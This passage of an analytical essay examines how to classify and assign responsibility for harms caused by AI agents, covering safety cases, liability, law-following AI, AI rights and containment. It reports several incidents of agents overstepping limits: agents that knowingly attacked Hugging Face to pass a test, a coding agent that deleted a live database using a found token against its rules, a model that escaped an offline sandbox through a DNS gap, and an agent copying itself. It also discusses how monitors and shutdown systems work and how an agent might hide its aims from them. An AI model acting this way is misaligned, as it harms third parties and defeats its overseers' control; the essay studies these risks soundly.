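Mixed cases can be assigned to their main cause. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its example, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write some of the software for its robots, which work alongside people. The safety case is meant to show that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or losses above $10 million.

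Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance between branches. Harm involving human malice gets 1 in 20,000, and harm without it gets the same. They then split the allowance for harm without malice equally between mistakes and scheming, which they define as intentionally and covertly pursuing an objective at odds with the company's intentions. The total comes out right:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

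They say the allowances can be added this way only if every scenario goes to exactly one branch, so they assign a scenario with several causes to the branch of the dominant one. They also acknowledge an open objection to their argument, that nobody has yet tested this rule on pathways that combine human and AI causes.

The caterer's case suggests that such a test could be difficult. The outsider's malice, the wide access and the agent's confusion were each necessary, so asking what would have happened without each one doesn't show which was dominant. Malice looks dominant if we want to assign blame, but the access matters more if we want to know what the firm should change.

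Overlap between branches only makes the total risk estimate more cautious, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The danger is that no branch covers a scenario, because the people responsible for each expect the others to cover it. Something close to this happened in the RobotCorp exercise, where the team developed the scheming branch and left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside the project. When they compared their work with British guidance on human insiders, they were surprised to find that they had ignored an AI system that helps a malicious person get into the company's systems, and one that has a harmful influence on employees. They acknowledge that in a real project, leaving misuse to another document might have been a sign that they had chosen the wrong pathways to focus on.

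Shah and colleagues allow a scenario to fall into more than one of their four areas, and they expect many real scenarios to do so. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the developer's control. They recommend including the measures for every area involved, but leave open whether some combinations need measures of their own. This rule is better for choosing protections, because leaving out a necessary measure is usually worse than including an unnecessary one. Sorting by dominant cause is useful when someone needs a single label, for instance to count incidents.

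Investigators can also avoid the choice after an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on aviation, where accident analysis examines both unsafe acts and the conditions that made them more likely. Investigators of the July intrusion could use this approach to examine the impossible tasks, the reachable package service and the training that rewarded workarounds together, without deciding which was the real cause. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asked companies to report the chain of events and analyse root causes, but in 2025 the EU had not yet described how to do the analysis.

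### Two, three or four categories

A two-way sort by human intent requires the least evidence, because the investigator only has to find out what people wanted and can often ask them. Separating faulty delegation from a goal of the agent's own requires finding out why the agent acted, which may depend on transcripts that only the hosting company has. The extra work is worthwhile when the answer changes what people should do. The retailer, for example, can rewrite a vague instruction but needs the developer to fix an aim that comes from the model.

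*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) makes a similar two-way division. It calls an agent that exceeds its user's wishes an "errant tool", like the shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. A "bad tool" helps bad people carry out their plans faster and on a larger scale. The paper then adds a problem of loyalty. A user wants an item for under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. It buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. This case fits neither category, because the user asked for nothing wrong and the agent did what the company wanted.

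DeepMind's definition of misuse doesn't cover this purchase either, because it concerns users who act against the developer. If malicious use includes harm intended by *any* person, it can cover the purchase, provided that overcharging the customer counts as something the company intended. "Malicious" is a strong word for a sales commission, but the category directs attention to the company rather than the wording of the customer's request.

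A three-way sort leaves out structural risk, one of DeepMind's four areas. Many agents, each doing a reasonable job for its own user, could together overwhelm a market or a public service without any malicious user, faulty instruction or agent pursuing its own goal. Other classifications neglect this too. Slattery and colleagues found risks from the interaction of multiple agents in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed.

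Sorting harms by where the goal came from also loses DeepMind's distinction between an agent that knows it is overstepping and one that doesn't. Adding a fourth source wouldn't restore it, because an agent can knowingly break a rule while working for a criminal, for an honest user or for itself. It is better to record the agent's knowledge separately, much as the MIT repository separates entity from intent. The Hugging Face intrusion would then be a case of faulty delegation in which some agents knew they were exceeding their authority.

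## The view that people are always answerable for what agents do

Some regulators, lawyers and executives think people are answerable for any harm an agent causes, whatever the reason the agent caused it, because people chose its goal, gave it access and decided which safeguards it would have. On this view, saying "the agent went rogue" leaves out the people whose decisions led to the harm, and it can shield a company from blame.

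Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, took this position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he added that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails, which log an agent's instructions and actions, later showed that it had done what it was told. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects that companies facing the FTC will now need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

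Ferguson doesn't hold every company in the chain answerable. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing software could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa's summary of the dissent, a company whose product has both lawful and unlawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. Someone can therefore believe that a person is always answerable for what an agent does without believing that the developer always is.

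The same month, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that of the 29 who responded, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 17% disagreed to some degree and 10% were neutral. Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, said that the phrase "autonomous decision maker" enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore distinguished autonomy in the engineering sense from autonomy in the moral or legal sense.

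Chesterman's distinction also shows why the 72% is hard to interpret. An engineer can treat an agent as autonomous when deciding how to restrict it, as Google DeepMind does in planning for a system that behaves like an untrusted insider, and still hold the company responsible for what the agent does. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University, who strongly disagreed with the statement, said that governance doesn't necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The panel is good evidence that informed people don't want agents to take the blame, but much weaker evidence that an agent's own goals don't matter when choosing safeguards.

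On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a Vatican meeting of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reports that he considered it more urgent to identify international bodies that could put existing principles into practice than to develop new principles.

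Legal personhood would let an AI agent own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Companies already have it, and their managers can still go to prison for crimes they commit at work, so personhood doesn't automatically remove human responsibility. But it usually limits what shareholders can lose. An AI agent with no money would protect the people behind it even more, because a victim who could sue only the agent would collect nothing. A law could require the agent to carry insurance, but a person would still have to buy it.

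### When the agent broke its instructions

Ferguson's claim about audit trails isn't true of every incident. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged in their own reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions. Brinsa describes another exception at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent had a credential problem while working in the company's staging environment, where software is tested before release. In an unrelated file, it found an access token, which works like a password, for the company's cloud provider. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database, which also deleted the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the cloud platform required no confirmation.

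PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. Brinsa argues that the agent still stayed within its access. That stretches the word "access", since finding the key to a safe in a colleague's drawer doesn't give an employee permission to open it. But Brinsa is right that keeping powerful tokens out of the agent's reach would have prevented the loss. Someone had left one where the agent could read it, and written rules could not make up for that.

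The view can therefore hold even if Ferguson's factual claim is false. A company may be answerable for an agent that disobeyed it, because the company decided how much damage a disobedient agent could do.

### Cause, fault and payment

"Answerable" can mean that a person caused the harm, that a person is at fault for it, or that a person should pay for it. People who defend the view often present evidence that a person caused the harm and then conclude that the person is at fault.

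The claim about cause is the easiest to defend. *Don't Blame the Bot* (Trent, 2026) argues that whatever a deployed system does, a human created the conditions that made it possible. An essay published by AIhub argues against the phrase "autonomous behavior" because it seems to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible, even though people chose the system's objectives and permitted actions.

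Both are right that people are always among the causes, but this is true of all three sources of harm. Someone trained and installed the scheduling agent that deleted the furniture retailer's records to make room for its own copy, just as someone told the other agent to clean up storage. Causes also include people whom nobody would blame. If a locksmith teaches a class and a former student uses what it taught to commit a burglary, the locksmith is one of the causes, but wasn't wrong to teach the class unless there was some warning.

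Being at fault requires more than being answerable. On the usual account, a person is at fault only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, enough about the risk. Porter, in a philosophy thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, discusses the argument that these systems create a "responsibility gap" because the people behind them don't sufficiently meet either condition. Porter answers that responsibility traces back to the people who delegated the task, in the sense that the outcome is attributable to them, which is a weaker claim than saying they deserve punishment.

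Not knowing what an agent will do is often a poor excuse, because the deployer knew that it was unpredictable. Someone who gives an unpredictable agent the power to delete a live database has taken an avoidable risk, even if they could not have guessed how the deletion would happen. This reasoning closes much of the gap in responsibility, but some deployers take every reasonable precaution and the agent does damage anyway. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that an agent's actions aren't independent of its creators, but criminal law can require more than ordinary fault. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the main US hacking statute requires a person to have accessed a system intentionally.

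The question of who should pay for a harm arises even when nobody is at fault. Suppose a theatre uses a well-tested agent to book rehearsal rooms, caps the agent's spending and checks the bookings every morning. One night the agent reserves every studio at a small dance school for the next day, for reasons the developer can't reconstruct. By the time the theatre notices and cancels, the school has called off its morning classes and refunded the students.

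Neither the theatre nor the dance school did anything wrong, but one of them will bear the loss unless someone else pays. The theatre chose to use the agent and benefits from it. It can also buy insurance, negotiate with the developer over who covers such losses, or stop using the agent if the losses are too high. The school could do none of this because it had no part in the arrangement. These are good reasons for the theatre to pay, whether or not it was careless. Employers are often in this position already, since the law can make them pay for an employee's mistake at work even if they hired and supervised the employee carefully.

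If the fault lies in the model, it may be fairer for the developer to pay, but victims can't count on that happening. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in legal liability, especially for model developers.

The claim that people are always answerable is therefore true if it means that people cause the harm, but often false if it means that they are at fault. It can also be a proposal that people should pay for the losses, which is fairly persuasive. Separating these questions makes investigators' work somewhat easier, because the dance school can be repaid without anyone proving whether the agent misread its task or had some aim of its own. The developer would still need to know which it was to fix the model.

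### The moral crumple zone

If a human must always answer for what an agent does, a company can pick someone to take the blame. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Similarly, a person who had little control over an automated system, usually the nearest employee, absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

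The article on the expert panel's answers gives advice that could lead to this. It recommends both to "name a human accountable for every decision" and to "govern the system, not the agent", so that responsibility also reaches the developers and the company that deploys the agent. SmarterArticles points out that a company can produce a name much more easily than it can arrange shared responsibility, and that a court or newspaper will look for the name first.

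SmarterArticles summarises a study in which Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems to support decisions. In some jobs, the system advised and the worker decided. In others, the system produced a default, such as a staff schedule, and workers had to justify any departure from it. The mismatch between control and accountability was greatest when the system made the decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. One worker said that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark".

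The researchers chose the 16 workers as contrasting cases, so the interviews can't show how common this is. The interviews also show workers explaining decisions they didn't make, which isn't the same as being punished for them. The systems made or supported decisions rather than acting through tools as agents do. The study is better evidence that companies have created the conditions for a moral crumple zone than that employees are already taking the blame for agents.

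A longer field study suggests that the arrangement can also make oversight worse. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić followed workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years. Having to justify decisions tended to push workers into going along with the AI, unless they went on learning from the people who heard their explanations. A company that relies on such workers to catch the AI's mistakes is less protected than it assumes.

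### Who could have prevented the harm

Defenders of human responsibility can reply that Elish objects to blaming the wrong person. Brinsa proposes that investigators find out who created the dangerous condition, who could reasonably have prevented the harm, and what each party knew and told its customers. In Brinsa's example, an employee asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent emails private information to the wrong person, the employee is the person closest to the harm but had the least power to prevent it.

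This test points to several parties in the PocketOS case. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored its backups elsewhere. The cloud provider could have required a second step before deleting a volume. Whoever built the agent could perhaps have made it stop and ask when a credential failed. The test is more useful than a search for one culprit because it identifies specific things to fix.

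Who is responsible under this test depends largely on what "reasonably" means. Suppose an insurer has a clerk approve 400 payments an hour that an agent has prepared. The clerk can reject any of them, so technically the clerk could have prevented every mistaken payment. But the clerk has only nine seconds to check each one, and the manager who set the quota had a much better chance of preventing the mistakes. Unless investigators ask how much time, information and authority each person had, they will again blame people who had little control, which is the problem of the moral crumple zone.

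When an agent acts too fast for anyone to intervene, responsibility usually shifts towards the people who set it up. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) draws on early research into control systems to argue that control fails when a system acts faster than its observers can respond. At PocketOS, nobody could have noticed and stopped the deletion in nine seconds, but someone could have removed the token weeks earlier. The paper also argues that accountability after the event fails structurally, since an investigation completed in 2027 can't undo what happened in 2025. This is too pessimistic about companies, which may take more care in 2025 if they expect an investigation, but it is a fair warning against treating a named owner as a safeguard in itself.

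### When the deployer is unknown, dead or unable to stop the agent

In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Chesterman (2026) thinks that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. It may then be clear in principle who is responsible, but knowing this may be of little help to the victim.

An unknown deployer may be at fault and owe compensation, but the victim can't collect it. Hugging Face was in this position for about a week in July 2026, but it could still lock the intruder out and replace stolen credentials without knowing who the deployer was. If the deployer is never found, any payment has to come from another source, such as the victim's insurer or a fund paid into by companies that deploy agents.

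A deployer who has died may be identifiable but can no longer give the agent orders. A retired accountant might set an agent to chase unpaid bills, pay for two years of hosting and die a month later. The agent would go on sending demands to people who had since settled their debts. The accountant may have been careless not to give the agent an end date, and the estate might have to compensate the recipients. But the person who can stop the messages works at the hosting company. Once the recipients have complained and the company has checked the facts, leaving the agent running is a new decision by a living person, who can be at fault for it.

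A deployer may also be alive and known but unable to stop the agent. If the retailer's scheduling agent had copied itself to servers that the retailer doesn't control, the retailer would still be one of the causes of any harm the copies did, and might owe money to anyone they harmed. It could be at fault for giving the agent a way out, and for hiding the escape or withholding the logs if it did so, but not for failing to shut down copies it could not reach. Shutting them down would fall to whoever runs the servers, and until they acted, other firms would have to block the copies themselves. A court could later order the retailer to compensate those firms, but that would not stop the copies.

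## The view that agents with aims of their own need separate measures

Most ways of preventing harm work through a person, by threatening them, informing them or asking them to confirm an action. These methods don't help much with the furniture retailer's scheduling agent, which deleted customer records for a purpose of its own. People who want a separate category for such cases argue that some measures must act on the agent itself, by shaping what it pursues, limiting what it can access or stopping it.

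### Weak and strong senses of an agent's own aim

An agent has an aim of its own in the weak sense when, to finish an assigned task, it adopts a sub-goal its deployer would reject. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove it. More time was useful to the assistant only because it had a task to complete. An aim in the strong sense persists across tasks and contexts, even where it doesn't help. The assistant would have such an aim if it kept removing time limits after finishing its work.

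Training can produce weak aims fairly directly. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks and adjusts it to make whatever led to a high score more likely, whether that was good work or a workaround. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, an agent trained on a boat-racing game scored more by repeatedly crashing into objects that awarded points than by finishing the race. Training on long, difficult tasks can also reward persistence in general. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's earlier systems tended to stop when they met a restriction, but a newer model built for long tasks kept probing. The same persistence had helped it disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry.

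How a strong aim might arise is more speculative. Different aims can produce the same behaviour in training, and so the same score. For example, a developer might train an agent on thousands of stock-ordering tasks where a full storeroom always earns the best score. The agent may learn to order what the shop needs, or it may learn to keep storerooms full. The difference appears only when the two aims conflict, as when a florist who is closing for August tells the agent to run down the stock and it keeps buying roses. Access and computing power help with almost any task, so a model might come to seek them in the same way. Experiments are needed to establish whether current models have such aims.

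A weak aim is hard to separate from faulty delegation because the assigned task explains it. If the agent drops the aim when it gets a different task, the people in charge can usually fix the problem by changing the task, the limits or the access. But a workaround that turns up in nearly every task is about as dangerous as a lasting aim. Some cases are also hard to place. OpenAI describes a model that noticed a computing resource had disappeared and began trying to log in to other machines, including some belonging to other employees, "without a good reason". It failed to get into the other employees' machines. The case is hard to place because the missing resource may explain why the model started searching, but doesn't explain why it went so far.

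### Agents that obey the law even when told otherwise

A developer could try to make an agent unwilling to do certain things, whatever its aims and whoever gives the orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should impose duties on AI agents about as broad as those on people, and should require developers to build agents that rigorously satisfy those duties. An agent would be loyal to the person it works for but would refuse to break the law for them. *Law-Following AI 1* (O'Keefe, 2022) defined a law-following agent as one motivated to obey the law whether or not the person it works for wants it to.

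The proposal is meant for agents that can do computer work as well as human experts, particularly in high-stakes settings such as government. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a government could staff itself with "AI henchmen", which would carry out unlawful orders more readily than human officials. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into fixed rules. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary because AI models can already read laws and reason about them, and future agents could track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

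Obeying the law would help with all three sources of harm. An agent that refused to hack would be useless to a criminal who wanted it to hack, and it would not have hacked a booking system for a man who wanted a place in a fitness class. Obeying the law would also limit how an agent could pursue an aim of its own, but the agent would still have that aim, and many unwanted acts are legal. An agent that rents servers it doesn't need, on an account it has permission to use, may not be breaking any law. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that agents should do nothing that would be illegal for their user to do, but they call this a starting point because laws are sometimes ambiguous or don't cover the case.

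In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, a critic argued that an AI system that followed human preferences would already obey any law that was obviously a good idea. This is true if the system follows the preferences of society as a whole. But an agent can also perfectly follow the preferences of a criminal user, and a separate commitment to the law matters most in that case.

The proposal assumes that training can make obedience to the law stronger than any conflicting aim. This is a strong assumption, because a developer who could do that reliably could probably also prevent many of the unwanted aims. An agent might also obey only when it expected someone to check. Law-following therefore looks more promising against criminal and careless users than against an agent with a strong aim of its own. Developers would have to train agents this way before release, and legislators would have to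 require it. O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following to complement the liability of developers, deployers and users, especially in government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits.

Some people object that a legal duty is meaningless if its bearer can't understand it. Courts don't impose duties on animals, and in 2014 a New York court wrote that chimpanzees cannot bear them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply partly by comparing agents to corporations, which have legal duties despite having no minds of their own. The comparison is imperfect because, as they acknowledge, the law controls a corporation by controlling the people who act for it, and an agent with its own aim may have no such people. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an analogue in Spanish law for giving agents duties without making them legal persons. This helps to show that the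 idea is legally coherent, but not that agents would comply.

A better reply is that the problem may not be a lack of understanding. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood that the attack went beyond their instructions, but they put passing the test ahead of following them.

### Rights that give an AI system something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect AI companies to create artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level systems that carry out long-term plans independently. They expect the goals of these systems to conflict with ours by default. In their view, existing law makes violent conflict more likely because it lets people shut down or retrain an AI system whenever they like and take everything it produces. The system therefore has little to lose by attacking people, and people who realise this have a reason to attack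 first.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are only an illustration, and in each cell the AI system's payoff comes first.

| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **AI system attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans don't attack, the AI system gets a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI system therefore does better by attacking whatever the humans do, and the same is true for the humans. Both sides end up with 1, although they would have had 3 each if neither had attacked.

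Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. A system could then work for pay and keep what it earned, and both sides would lose future trade if they fought. Suppose this trade raises each side's payoff from mutual peace from 3 to 5. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful partner, but a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. These rights can therefore make peace stable once both sides trust each other, but they don't create that trust. Salib and Goldstein think that a right only to be spared needless harm would do less, because it gives the two sides nothing to trade.

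This proposal assumes an AI system with an aim in the strong sense, one that plans ahead, values what money can buy and believes that courts will protect its property. A research assistant that removes a time limit to finish its task has no use for money of its own. The system must also be unable to win a conflict easily, because if attacking a peaceful partner were worth 10 to it, trade worth 2 would not prevent the attack. Legislatures and courts would have to act before any conflict began and decide who owns the money when a system makes a thousand copies of itself. *Beyond Control*, a forum essay in favour of the proposal, argues that relying on guardrails and duties alone may be dangerously unstable. That is a reason to study rights for future systems, but a weak reason to grant them to agents like those in the July intrusion, which were mostly trying to pass a test.

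Opponents worry that rights for AI would weaken human accountability, for instance by leaving victims to sue an agent with no money. Supporters can answer that an agent's rights need not cancel anyone else's duties. A victim could have a claim against both the agent and the developer, and the agent's earnings would be an extra source of compensation. This works in principle, but companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for a law that replaced their liability with the agent's.

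Property and contract rights also conflict with the next group of measures, because an agent would need them to rent servers and keep itself running without anyone's permission.

### Limiting credentials, money and computing

Limits on an agent's resources work whatever the agent is trying to do. To keep operating without a person's help, an agent needs a running copy of a model, a computer for its programs, passwords or access keys, and usually some money. Suppose a museum gives its ticketing agent a £200 prepaid card and passwords that expire every Friday unless a named employee renews them. If the employee leaves and everyone forgets about the agent, it loses its access within a week. The same rule would have stopped the dead accountant's agent from chasing settled debts. But the agent will also stop if the employee is ill and nobody else remembers to renew the passwords.

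The limits fail if the agent can find more resources elsewhere. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. An internal model also published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a site for sharing code, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. The museum can't cut off these outside resources on its own. The companies that issue keys would also have to look for exposed ones and cancel them, and cloud providers and banks would have to refuse accounts to customers they can't identify.

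After the July intrusion, OpenAI reduced "standing privileges", which are permissions an account holds all the time rather than only when a job requires them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The agents had escaped through one such service. The upgrade was costly, and in August many of OpenAI's jobs were still on hold until the company could move them to safer environments.

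These defences work only if the agent can't get around the barriers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that sandboxes, the software enclosures in which companies run agents, are "notoriously insecure". Khlaaf used to audit systems of the kind found in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. An OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch every route a creative AI might find.

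An agent can be kept offline during training and testing, but one that answers customers' emails has to be online. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, makes a similar distinction. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline because it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring, so the model's aims matter more as its access widens.

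### Halting the agent and warning the victims

An agent needs new output from its model to choose each step, so whoever runs the model can stop the agent by withholding that output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that does this for the company's research. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models examine an agent's reasoning and actions, and if they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the servers running the model check whether the job still has permission and reject the request.

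This takes up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. It works even if the researcher who wrote the job didn't include an off switch. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it governs.

The system doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it works only if the agent runs on OpenAI's servers, can't interfere with them, and has done something a monitor recognises. OpenAI told reporters in August that closer monitoring of written reasoning would help it understand "what the model's actual goals are", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An agent that left its real aim out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch this way.

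An incident on 20 September 2026 shows why the method of stopping an agent matters. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. A working 35-second halt would have removed most of this delay, but not the minutes before the alert. Even 35 seconds can be too long, since the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in about nine seconds.

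Halting a job doesn't remove an aim that the agent acquired in training. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident and planned a new run with more alignment work. If the agent had instead picked up the aim from notes left by earlier agents, deleting the notes might have been enough to remove it.

In some cases, someone other than the agent's usual user has to decide whether to restart it. For long tasks, OpenAI has a monitor that can pause a session and prompt the user to review it before the work continues. That suits faulty delegation, where the user knows what the task was meant to achieve. When nobody is directing the agent, the developer or the hosting company has to appoint someone to decide.

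Control Room covers OpenAI's research. 凤凰网 reports that the company's public services run on a more centralised setup, with a separate way to take models down. Neither Control Room nor that takedown method can stop a stolen copy, or a model with public weights, on someone else's computers. Only the owner of those computers or their internet provider can.

Halting the model also doesn't stop programs that the agent has already started. A script that sends invoices every hour will keep sending them. Responders have to find and stop these programs, and the owner of each affected service has to cancel any passwords or keys the agent obtained, which owners can do only if someone tells them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian website for Medicare statistics, but TechSpot reports that the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence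 that the agent had seen individual patients' records. If the agent had taken a working password, it or anyone else who found the password could have used it during those months.

When no one is directing an agent, its developer may be the only one who knows whom to warn. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, according to 日本時事新聞, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. This is better than leaving the decision to the team whose model caused the incident, but the victim still depends on the company's willingness to disclose it.

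### Emergencies beyond one company's control

If an agent has copied itself to servers in many countries, no single company can halt it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic cases into those where regaining control would be extremely damaging and those where it would be impossible. The impossible cases call for investment now in restricting what an AI system could attack, because nobody could stop the system later. In the others, governments and companies could still shut the agent down if they accepted the damage. Responders may not know at first which kind of case they face, so plans have to allow for both.

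*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, recommends among other things that governments help protect model weights. Protecting the weights makes the later steps easier, because an agent without its own copy still depends on a company that can cut it off. RAND also runs exercises in which participants play the committee of senior US officials that would advise on an AI crisis.

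China has begun to plan for AI emergencies through its existing disaster system. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide in September 2025 on emergency response for generative AI services. A guide for service providers is most useful when a provider is still running the model, and would help less against copies hosted without the provider's knowledge.

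112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan* summarises three last resorts that RAND has analysed for that situation: using another AI system to destroy the first, shutting down the internet, and setting off nuclear weapons to produce an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. All three are meant for an agent that has a strong aim and can survive ordinary attempts to remove it, which goes far beyond anything in the July intrusion. The first could leave the world with a second agent that nobody controls. The other two would cut off hospitals, banks and the responders. Michael Vermeer, a senior researcher at RAND, says that we are unprepared for a malicious AI system that has spread around the world. Cloud companies could first try a coordinated shutdown, which is much less drastic, if they had agreed in advance who may order it and how to recognise the agent's copies.

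## The view that defences should work whatever the source

Some researchers want society to rely mainly on protecting whatever people or agents might attack, whatever the reason for the attack, because this protection can work without identifying the attacker. For example, a firm that has already fixed a flaw doesn't need to recognise an intruder who would use it. A coordinated shutdown, by contrast, works only if cloud companies can recognise the agent's copies.

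Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They argue that the main defences against misuse must be "downstream" of the model, in the systems and institutions where its output has effects. They say the main defence against misaligned AI is also downstream, because hardening those systems and institutions protects against both.

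### Why Narayanan and Kapoor look downstream

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor think attackers will always get round this training, because whether a request is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. In their phishing example, an attacker scans social media, picks out employees, writes persuasive emails and uses the stolen passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell phishing from marketing, because the plan is visible only in the attacker's software, which joins the steps together. A developer could give the model more information about its users, but this would create new personal data to steal. It would also break the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which people developed against human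 attackers.

This argument about missing context doesn't by itself extend to misalignment, because a model with an aim of its own may know exactly what it is doing. For misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on how organisations adopt technology. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to settle the question.

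The July intrusion is evidence against relying on adoption as a filter, because the agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had trusted the research model with consequential work. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still see the recent incidents as primarily a security problem, but they now emphasise AI control much more, which means restricting and monitoring agents so that they can't do serious harm even if their aims are bad. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem. They also think extra money will probably achieve more if companies spend it on control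 than on alignment.

This update changes who has to defend against agents. The 2025 essay's examples are mostly measures for potential victims and the makers of their software to take, whereas control is up to the company running the agent. Neither kind of defence requires knowing why an agent misbehaves, but potential victims can't apply control to another company's agent. Hugging Face, for example, had no way to improve the containment around OpenAI's test.

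A more persuasive argument for the view holds whichever forecast about AI is right. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit damage, "regardless of whether these incidents are accidents or attacks". People can support early warning systems and stronger defences whether or not they expect rogue AI. One critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, calls their view of AI deeply wrong but thinks their policy conclusions may be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this agreement has limits. Making powerful models widely available might help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

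### How one defence can cover several sources

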